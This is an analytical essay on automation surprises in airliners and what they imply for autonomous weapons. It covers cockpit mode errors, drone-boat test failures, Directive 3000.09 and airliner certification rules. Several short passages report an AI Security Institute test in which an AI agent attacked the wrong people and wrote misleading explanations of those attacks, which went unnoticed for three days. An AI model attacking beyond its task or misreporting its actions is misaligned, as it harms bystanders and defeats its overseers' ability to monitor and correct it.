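The crash is also hard to use as evidence against autonomous weapons, because it began when a machine handed control to people who weren't ready for it, and a machine that never hands over control can't fail in that way. Such a machine would still have to cope with the frozen sensors, and how well it did would depend on whether its designers had foreseen them. The crash is more relevant to weapons that a person monitors, because it shows that someone can spot the original fault in seconds and still not regain control.

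### What war adds

Nobody was trying to mislead the Air France crew, but an enemy will try to break into a weapon's software, send it false signals, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that commanders may not want their own weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could then counter them more easily. A change that helps an operator anticipate a weapon may therefore help the enemy too, whereas helping a pilot anticipate the autopilot has no obvious drawback.

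Jamming can cut the radio link between a weapon and the person who is supposed to intervene. Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does without the link, and Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also fire in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one attacks new targets that it selects itself. With a fail-deadly design, an enemy jammer could in effect cause an indirect mode change, turning a weapon that people can stop into one they can't. UNIDIR raises the possibility of commanders causing the same change by ordering radio silence to preserve surprise.

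Militaries also get few realistic rehearsals. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company said they needed considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that select targets. Even the tests militaries do hold can be too easy. *Machine Failing* reports that in early sea trials of Aegis, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell a test was about to begin when other aircraft left.

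Scharre also worries that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can follow. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Researchers still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices drop too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. No one could halt a war this way. Such a "flash war" remains speculation, because nobody has seen large numbers of autonomous weapons fight each other.

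His best case for keeping a person in the decision is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American nuclear missiles on 26 September 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov used context that the warning system lacked, but context can also mislead people, as it did the crew of the Vincennes. They were in a battle, which made an attacking F-14 seem likely and an airliner easy to dismiss.

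### Recognising targets with trained software

Fairly simple software can recognise a radar by its signal, but recognising a tank or a truck in a picture generally takes software trained on examples. Scharre describes a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which such software was given images that people would see as static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The researchers had created the images to fool the software, so the study doesn't show how often it would be wrong about ordinary pictures, but an enemy would also be trying to fool it. The errors were nothing like human ones, so a supervisor couldn't anticipate them by imagining what might confuse a person.

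Conditions can change after training, too. UNIDIR gives the example of a weapon used where any unidentified moving vehicle is a legitimate target. If an ambulance or a bus full of civilians arrives, the weapon needs to detect that the situation has changed. UNIDIR also repeats a story about software that seemed to recognise tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. It acknowledges that the story may be apocryphal, so the story can only illustrate the danger.

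Both papers are ten years old, but people still find it hard to know the limits of trained systems. Ford's manual left out a limit that applied in the San Antonio crash, and successive OpenAI models behaved very differently in the AI Security Institute's 2026 simulations. None of these systems selects targets for a weapon, but the cases suggest that someone launching an autonomous weapon would have trouble predicting its mistakes from the outside, especially after an update.

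### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had several failures in 2025 while testing small uncrewed boats off California. DefenseScoop first reported that on 23 June, one of these boats was under tow at Channel Islands Harbor when it overturned the support boat in front of it. According to Reuters, the uncrewed boat, made by BlackSea Technologies, had suddenly accelerated and thrown the support boat's captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

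An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, appears to describe the same accident. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released a safety lock meant to stop the boat from switching into autonomous mode. If this is the same accident, it closely resembles what happened on the John S. McCain, where one sailor's input changed how the ship responded to another. Engineers then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, both familiar remedies from aviation.

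In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea made one of the boats and its rival Saronic made the other. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode up onto the first. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. That explanation rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

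Far more boats failed in May, over a dozen of them during one exercise, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. They were running Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, and personnel were still towing them to shore at 9 am the next day. These details come from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted on a blog hostile to the company, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. In a follow-up report that the newspaper saw, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said such problems were typical of weapons development.

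The May failure is a real but mild example of many machines with the same software failing together. The boats weren't attacking anything, so the main consequence was a night of towing. Trials are also meant to find problems, and we can't tell from these incidents how often autonomous boats fail or whether crewed boats would have done better.

In July 2026 the Navy confirmed that BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) had taken part in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). By October one of the Navy's drone boats was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

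### Would people do better?

Removing the operator prevents some surprises. The MD-88 captain couldn't have cancelled the level-off without a wheel to turn, and Air France 447 wouldn't have had a handover without pilots. But people still have to program, launch, recover and maintain an autonomous weapon, and they can make mode errors. The June accident apparently began when a person on a dock sent the wrong command. UNIDIR calls the idea that automation simply replaces human work the "substitution myth", because automation usually changes what people have to do and can make it more demanding.

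People also attack the wrong targets, sometimes more often than a machine would. Suppose 40 of the invented drones fly every night for 1,000 nights. When people approve each target, one flight in 100 ends in a single wrong strike, for a total of 400 over the whole period. The autonomous version has a flaw that appears on only one night, when every drone fires all six missiles at the wrong targets, causing 240 wrong strikes that night.

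- With human approval: 40,000 flights ÷ 100 = 400 wrong strikes, spread over nearly three years
- Autonomous: 40 × 6 = 240 wrong strikes, all in one night

The autonomous drones do less harm in total. Human approval would still be preferable under Scharre's argument if 240 wrong strikes in one night were worse than 400 scattered ones. That could well be true in a crisis, when a sudden mass attack might start a war, but in a long war already under way the lower total might matter more. His conclusion about damage potential is therefore sound, but it doesn't show which weapon is safer overall.

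The odds of a rare failure are also very hard to know beforehand. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost another shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

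Designers can reduce the uncertainty by giving a weapon a narrow task in a limited area. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can shoot down rockets and missiles automatically while a person monitors them. These weapons protect ships, bases and vehicles with people on board or nearby, who can physically switch them off. Scharre accepts that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable under such limits. But these limits help only while the surroundings match what designers planned for, and in 2003 Patriot's did not. Scharre's argument therefore applies most strongly to weapons that travel far, stay out for hours and carry many shots, because their surroundings are the most likely to change before anyone can reach the weapon.

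A person who approves targets limits the damage only if they can tell good targets from bad. An operator who approved everything on the screen would let the hypothetical drone fire all six missiles. Scharre assumes that operators have enough information and take an active part. UNIDIR is more doubtful. It applies Woods and Sarter's three conditions for surprise to autonomous weapons and expects operators to have a very incomplete picture on all three counts, so a person added as a backup might not be reliable. UNIDIR argues by analogy, since its paper has no data on weapon operators, but the case of the Patriot crews who trusted a false symbol is consistent with its argument.

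### How to prevent accidents

Scharre's claim that some failures are inevitable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out a theory of "normal accidents" in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one event leads to the next with little slack in between. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems and the operators all responded within 13 seconds, but none of them dealt with the cause. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

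On this view, adding more safeguards can backfire, because safeguards can themselves fail or interact in unexpected ways. It is better to add slack, or to do without the system if it is too dangerous. Scharre sees human approval as a form of slack, since it stops one mistaken attack from leading straight to the next. But the theory is hard to test. If accidents are inevitable only "over a long enough time horizon", as Scharre puts it, even a long spell without one doesn't count against it.

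Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They point to groups such as aircraft carrier crews, which run dangerous technology with few accidents by training constantly, learning from near misses and listening to whoever knows most. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next forty years, it lost no submarines certified under the programme.

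Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match SUBSAFE across all their autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR adds that a careful crew can do less for a machine that operates far away. But much of SUBSAFE consists of checks made before a submarine goes to sea, and a military could make similar checks before launching a weapon. Knowing what to check would be harder, because a faulty weld is easier to define than a faulty judgement about a target.

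*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that both schools start too late, after contractors have settled the design with little input from users. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project who had served on warships in Vietnam, urged his managers to add an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They didn't, and in 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had to compare successive altitude readings to tell which way an aircraft was moving.

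Ding's clearest example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Here the operators' behaviour surprised the designers. The failure was foreseeable, so it wasn't the kind of accident Perrow described, and a more disciplined crew wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

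Ding argues that involving users works, citing flight-planning software that the US Air Force developed with their constant feedback. When the 2021 evacuation of Kabul overloaded the software, engineers and users fixed the problem within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but it is one success over 17 days, and the software scheduled aircraft rather than choosing targets. Ding also chose three well-known accidents instead of comparing accident rates across development methods, so the article shows how leaving users out can cause accidents but doesn't measure how many accidents their involvement would prevent.

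These explanations lead to different recommendations, but they can all be partly true. Involving operators early should remove traps that they would recognise, such as the missing indicator. Careful organisations should catch some of the rest. Perrow's theory applies to the surprises that remain, and limits on range, ammunition and time in the air would reduce the damage these could do. The drone-boat trials are consistent with this. The Pentagon described them as an "iterative approach, between operators and industry", much as Ding would recommend. They led to a clearer mode display, but only after a boat had capsized.

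### What carries over from the cockpit

Airline crews and weapon operators face the most similar problem before a mission begins, when a pilot programming a descent hours ahead and a commander launching an autonomous weapon both have to predict what the automation will do in conditions that may change. Pilots struggled to explain the harder of the five puzzling events even on a questionnaire, so planning an attack without time pressure doesn't guarantee that people will understand the weapon. The research on displays and mode errors also applies to anyone who sets up or monitors a weapon.

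The rate of surprises in the Dutch survey comes from routine airline flying, so it can't be applied to weapons, and nobody has a comparable count for them. The usual way of recovering doesn't apply either. Airline crews often noticed a surprise only from what the aircraft did, but they could usually still correct it. With a weapon, the first visible sign may be an explosion in the wrong place. The evidence about pilots taking over from an autopilot is relevant to weapons that a person monitors, but not to those that nobody can contact.

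The aviation industry also learns from a huge number of flights. Crews file confidential reports, and manufacturers and airlines can correct a problem knowing that the next flight will be much like the last. Armed forces fight less often, may keep their failures secret and face enemies who adapt. The drone-boat trials came closest to aviation's shared learning after the support boat capsized, when, according to Manson, rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons.

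## Two rules written to prevent surprises: airliner certification and US weapons policy

Aviation regulators turned the research on cockpit surprises into a design rule, numbered 25.1302. Europe's aviation safety agency adopted it in 2007 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2013, in nearly the same words. It covers the equipment that pilots of large airliners use from their seats. Any behaviour of that equipment that matters to flying the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Pilots must also be able to see the effects of their actions when safety depends on it, and the equipment should help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect.

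The nearest equivalent for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", even against an enemy who adapts. The weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status".

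The directive doesn't specify who must anticipate a weapon's behavior, so a weapon could behave exactly as its testers anticipated and still surprise a soldier. The airliner rule addresses this problem more directly, because it judges equipment by whether trained crews can use it safely. But the directive also requires a weapon to stop or seek an operator's input before continuing if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. This requirement has no counterpart in the cockpit, and it would limit the damage from behavior that nobody had foreseen.

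The directive says people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is its best-known phrase, but it has no agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. In 2016 the United States told the UN that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

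### Who has to show what

| | Rule 25.1302 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show compliance | The manufacturer | The armed service or defence agency developing the weapon |
| Who decides | The aviation authority; in the US, some of the manufacturer's own employees act on its behalf | Senior Pentagon officials for some weapons, the ordinary procurement process for the rest |
| Evidence | Comparison with earlier designs, analysis, and trials with pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft | Checks of hardware and software, then realistic tests during development and in operational conditions |
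| What happens on failure | No approval without a change or an exemption; the authority can also order repairs to aircraft in service | Officials can refuse to approve development or use, but the department can waive the senior review for urgent military need |

Neither rule specifies how rare a surprise must be, and trials with people often miss rare ones. Suppose a design would confuse one pilot in 50. If a manufacturer tried it on 20 pilots, the chance that none would be confused would be 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. The design would probably pass, and an airline with 1,000 pilots could expect it to confuse about 20 of them.

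The manufacturer also has to recognise pilots' confusion as a design fault. Woods and Sarter found that designers shown evidence of such confusion often replied that the system had "performed as designed" or that the pilots had behaved erratically. Under Rule 25.1302, "performed as designed" is an inadequate reply, because a system can perform as designed and still be unpredictable to its crew.

### Would the airliner rule have caught the known cases?

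An evaluator applying the rule would probably have found the problem with the A320 display involved in the Strasbourg crash. Similar digits could mean a descent rate or an angle, which the evaluator could see by looking at the display in both modes.

The MD-88 level-off would have been harder to catch. A climb control that silently cancels the altitude limit is not predictable, so the design breaks the rule as written. But a test pilot would have discovered this only by turning that control during the short period when the autopilot was already levelling off. Model checking would find the flaw, but the rule doesn't require manufacturers to use it.

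The aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam and San Francisco belonged to types certified in the 1990s, before the rule existed. A later decision suggests that regulators might have approved them even under closer scrutiny. While assessing the Boeing 787, European regulators noticed that its automatic throttle had the same kind of exception as the 777's, in which it would not activate to restore a falling speed. They warned that such exceptions could cause automation surprises and recommended removing them, but approved the aircraft anyway, partly because pilots already used the feature on earlier Boeings. That familiarity is a weak argument, because the Asiana pilot misunderstood the same feature.

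### What the 737 MAX changed

The two MAX crashes exposed a problem with the evidence behind certification. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down, assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. FAA guidance allowed this assumption. In 2020 a congressional investigation reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. An activation could last about ten seconds, so a pilot who took that long to react would stop it only near its end, rather than before the halfway point as a four-second reaction would.

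Boeing's tests had also been too simple. The NTSB found in 2019 that the company had moved the stabiliser in the simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore dealt with only one symptom of the failure, without the stall warning and conflicting speed readings that occupied the Lion Air crew. A test like this could convince an examiner that pilots can intervene, even though it leaves out most of what would make it difficult to do so.

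Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act directs the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. That should make the FAA less likely to overlook a function like MCAS, though it doesn't ensure that pilots are told about it.

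In 2022 the FAA also advised airlines on training pilots to manage the flight path both by hand and through the automation. In 2024 it tightened its rules on safety assessments, particularly for hidden faults that become dangerous only when something else fails.

Congress was less firm about warnings. The 2020 law gave the FAA two years before it had to stop certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. When the last two versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Keeping the old system had some value because it kept the MAX cockpits similar, so pilots who move between them have fewer differences to remember.

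Realistic response times are also hard to measure. Some airline pilots interviewed for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, by Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, said they were not easily surprised in simulators, because they expected something to go wrong there and sometimes knew the scenario in advance. Reaction times from such sessions are probably shorter than on an ordinary flight.

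### Which weapons get the closest review

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of procurement for the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot and Aegis largely fit these descriptions. They must still meet the directive's testing and interface requirements, but the weapons with the best-documented surprises get less scrutiny from senior officials. Patriot's record in 2003 gives reason to doubt the exemption's premise that a supervisor makes such weapons safer.

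The directive's wording on interfaces would have applied directly to the F/A-18 shootdown if the directive had existed then. If the interface had shown which actions the system would perform, the crew should have been able to see that, in automatic mode, the launchers could fire once they were made ready. It is unclear whether anyone would have enforced this, since the Army kept Patriot in service despite troubling results in operational tests before and after 2003.

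The Gettysburg shootdown happened in December 2024, almost two years after the current directive took effect. The people on watch didn't know that their equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was failing, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's "transparent feedback on system status". But the directive mainly covers how the military designs, tests and approves weapons, and much of what went wrong aboard the Gettysburg was a failure to report and repair known faults.

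Some systems fall outside the directive altogether:

- It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not have covered the Navy's drone boats when they were unarmed, even though a mistaken command appears to have set one of them moving by itself.
- It excludes cyber capabilities. A military hacking agent that attacked the wrong people, as Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's test, would not come under it.
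- It doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

A weapon can also change category without any change to its hardware. Some weapons can select and attack targets by themselves, but military policy is to use them as semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. The directive requires senior review of weapons intended for both autonomous and semi-autonomous use. For the operator, these are two modes of the same weapon, and someone who is wrong about which one is active could make the same mistake as the Patriot officer.

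Even the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves room for surprise. Such a weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A commander who thought they had approved an attack on one formation could be surprised when the drones search the whole area.

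The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those officials approved. A model retrained in a software update can behave very differently without looking any different, so someone would have to test it first to find out whether it needed the review.

### An update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which made the update due on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 directive is apparently still in force.

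The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. None of its definitions covers whether an operator can predict what the system will do, although it requires training on the limitations of AI. It also calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers.

Critics want the existing directive to cover AI in more detail. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific protocols for testing AI. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has to issue those separately. CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent surprises, because an operator who approves a target may not know how the software chose it.

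Congress may also put more of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators have adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and that weapons record how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could become the military counterpart of NASA's incident reports. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that is supposed to check whether weapons work as anticipated.

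A separate provision, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the department to give notice when it grants a waiver. This would help outsiders see how often the department waives review because of urgency.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and officials from four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

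Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles also come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way the directive is. But the AI Security Institute took three days to discover its agents' attacks, so uncertainty about monitoring is worrying in a project that selects targets.

### Do displays, simpler modes and training work?

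Both rules are based on the assumption that good design and training can prevent surprises or help people recover. The evidence is strongest for displays, since pilots spotted some problems sooner with Vakil and Hansman's side view of the predicted path. But such a display requires a predictable path, and a drone searching for targets may not have one.

Evidence for simpler modes is less direct. Rushby's repairs to the autopilot involved no real pilots, and Vakil and Hansman's complexity scores don't show that fewer modes would mean fewer surprises. A better test would give similar pilots the same tasks, some with the full set of modes and others with a reduced set. Neither rule limits the number of modes.

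For the Netherlands Aerospace Centre's *Startle Effect Management*, researchers and the airline KLM developed and tested training in a short technique for crews to use after a startling or surprising event. Forty KLM pilots tried it in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators, mostly in May and June 2016. Assessors scored the pilots' behaviour with KLM's own marking system.

Pilots who applied the technique were better at gathering information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching plus simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, and the course fitted into an ordinary training slot. The researchers thought pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. The participants were volunteers, and the team that designed the technique also evaluated it, so the benefit might be smaller across an airline.

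Better information-gathering matters because the crews in the accidents often stayed with their first explanation. In the version a major European airline later adopted, a pilot announces a "reset", sits back, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the arms and shoulders, and asks how the other pilot is doing. The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing conclusions. That last step might have led someone aboard the John S. McCain to ask which station controlled the steering.

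Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed ten pilots trained in this method, and all of them valued it. One crew had noticed a warning light they had previously missed. But the pilots saw no real benefit in using it for automation surprises. One said that in about 90 per cent of such cases pilots are "fully aware but just expected something else". That estimate fits the Dutch survey, where most surprises were minor, but we can infer little from it about the few in which a crew keeps misreading the situation.

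Ten people from one airline, seven of them instructors, are too few to settle the matter. A larger follow-up survey found no significant difference in how useful pilots considered the method for startle and for surprise. Memory also distorts the answers. Some pilots described the bad effects of being surprised, then said they hadn't used the method because they "weren't really surprised".

The interviews revealed a more basic difficulty, which the researchers call the "startle paradox". The more stressed pilots are, the more they need the method and the stronger their urge to skip it and act. Surprise can also be hard to recognise in oneself. As one pilot put it, "You can't judge if you need it because you don't realize it." A colleague may notice first, which is one reason the pilots especially valued the step of checking on each other. An operator supervising a weapon alone would not have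 that help, and a Patriot crew with ten seconds would barely have time to start the method.

Cost also limits training. Woods and Sarter observed that when airlines find a better way to teach, competition pushes them to shorten training rather than raise its standard.

### Interfaces for weapons that select targets

UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) also examines how far the interface can keep such weapons under control. It draws on existing research, interviews with eight experts and lessons from the car industry. The study didn't test any weapon interface, so it is better evidence of what designers should worry about than of which designs work.

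Puscas distinguishes three ways to control an autonomous weapon. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example by limiting its targets, restrict where it operates, or supervise it during use. The interface matters most during supervision, because circumstances may change after the plan is made. Operators can't use even a perfect display to supervise a weapon that has lost its radio link, so control of that weapon depends on the first two methods.

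An interface gives operators control only if they can achieve their aims with it and have had adequate training. Puscas expects both conditions to become harder to meet as weapons gain more autonomy. If a weapon continues to learn in service, an operator's training and mental model can go out of date.

One proposed remedy is a dashboard that explains part of an AI system's reasoning. Puscas considers such efforts important but warns that they add complexity, which can undermine human control. The early diagnostic systems that Woods and Patterson described had the same problem. Written explanations can also mislead, as the AI Security Institute found with those Mythos 5 generated for its attacks.

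*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives more specific advice, with fourteen guidelines for human-machine teams drawn from a review of 120 articles. One guideline is to show current data alongside past values and what should happen next. At Amsterdam, a display that compared actual thrust with the thrust needed to hold the selected speed would have made the idle engines stand out.

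In another guideline, for complex and uncertain surroundings, the researchers prefer continuous graphs that are always visible to symbols that appear only under set conditions. A Patriot crew watching a graph of a track's speed and height might have questioned why a track marked as a missile was flying like an aircraft. The graph would have to be very easy to read, because the interceptors near Karbala launched before anyone had checked the data.

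The researchers revised their guidelines twice, after feedback from eight and then thirteen practitioners who used them to assess existing designs. The feedback shows whether designers can apply the guidelines, but the researchers did not measure whether operators of a redesigned system were surprised less often.

### Where the UN talks stand

A group of government experts has met formally in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain types of arms. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the core goals remained unmet, largely because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. No binding agreement on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

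The group's earlier texts deal with surprise only indirectly. In 2019 its members agreed that the interaction between people and machines should keep the use of these weapons lawful, and that the extent of that interaction should depend on the circumstances and the weapon's capabilities. The chair's summary of the group's 2020 discussions, which Puscas quotes, goes further, saying that a commander or operator should exercise judgment through limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, operating time and area of movement. Neither passage says how predictable a weapon should be to its operator, what the operator must understand or what the interface has to show. The Pentagon's directive is more specific on all three points.

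The proposed limits could still prevent some surprises that a better interface would not, because a commander can set them without understanding how the weapon's software recognises a target.
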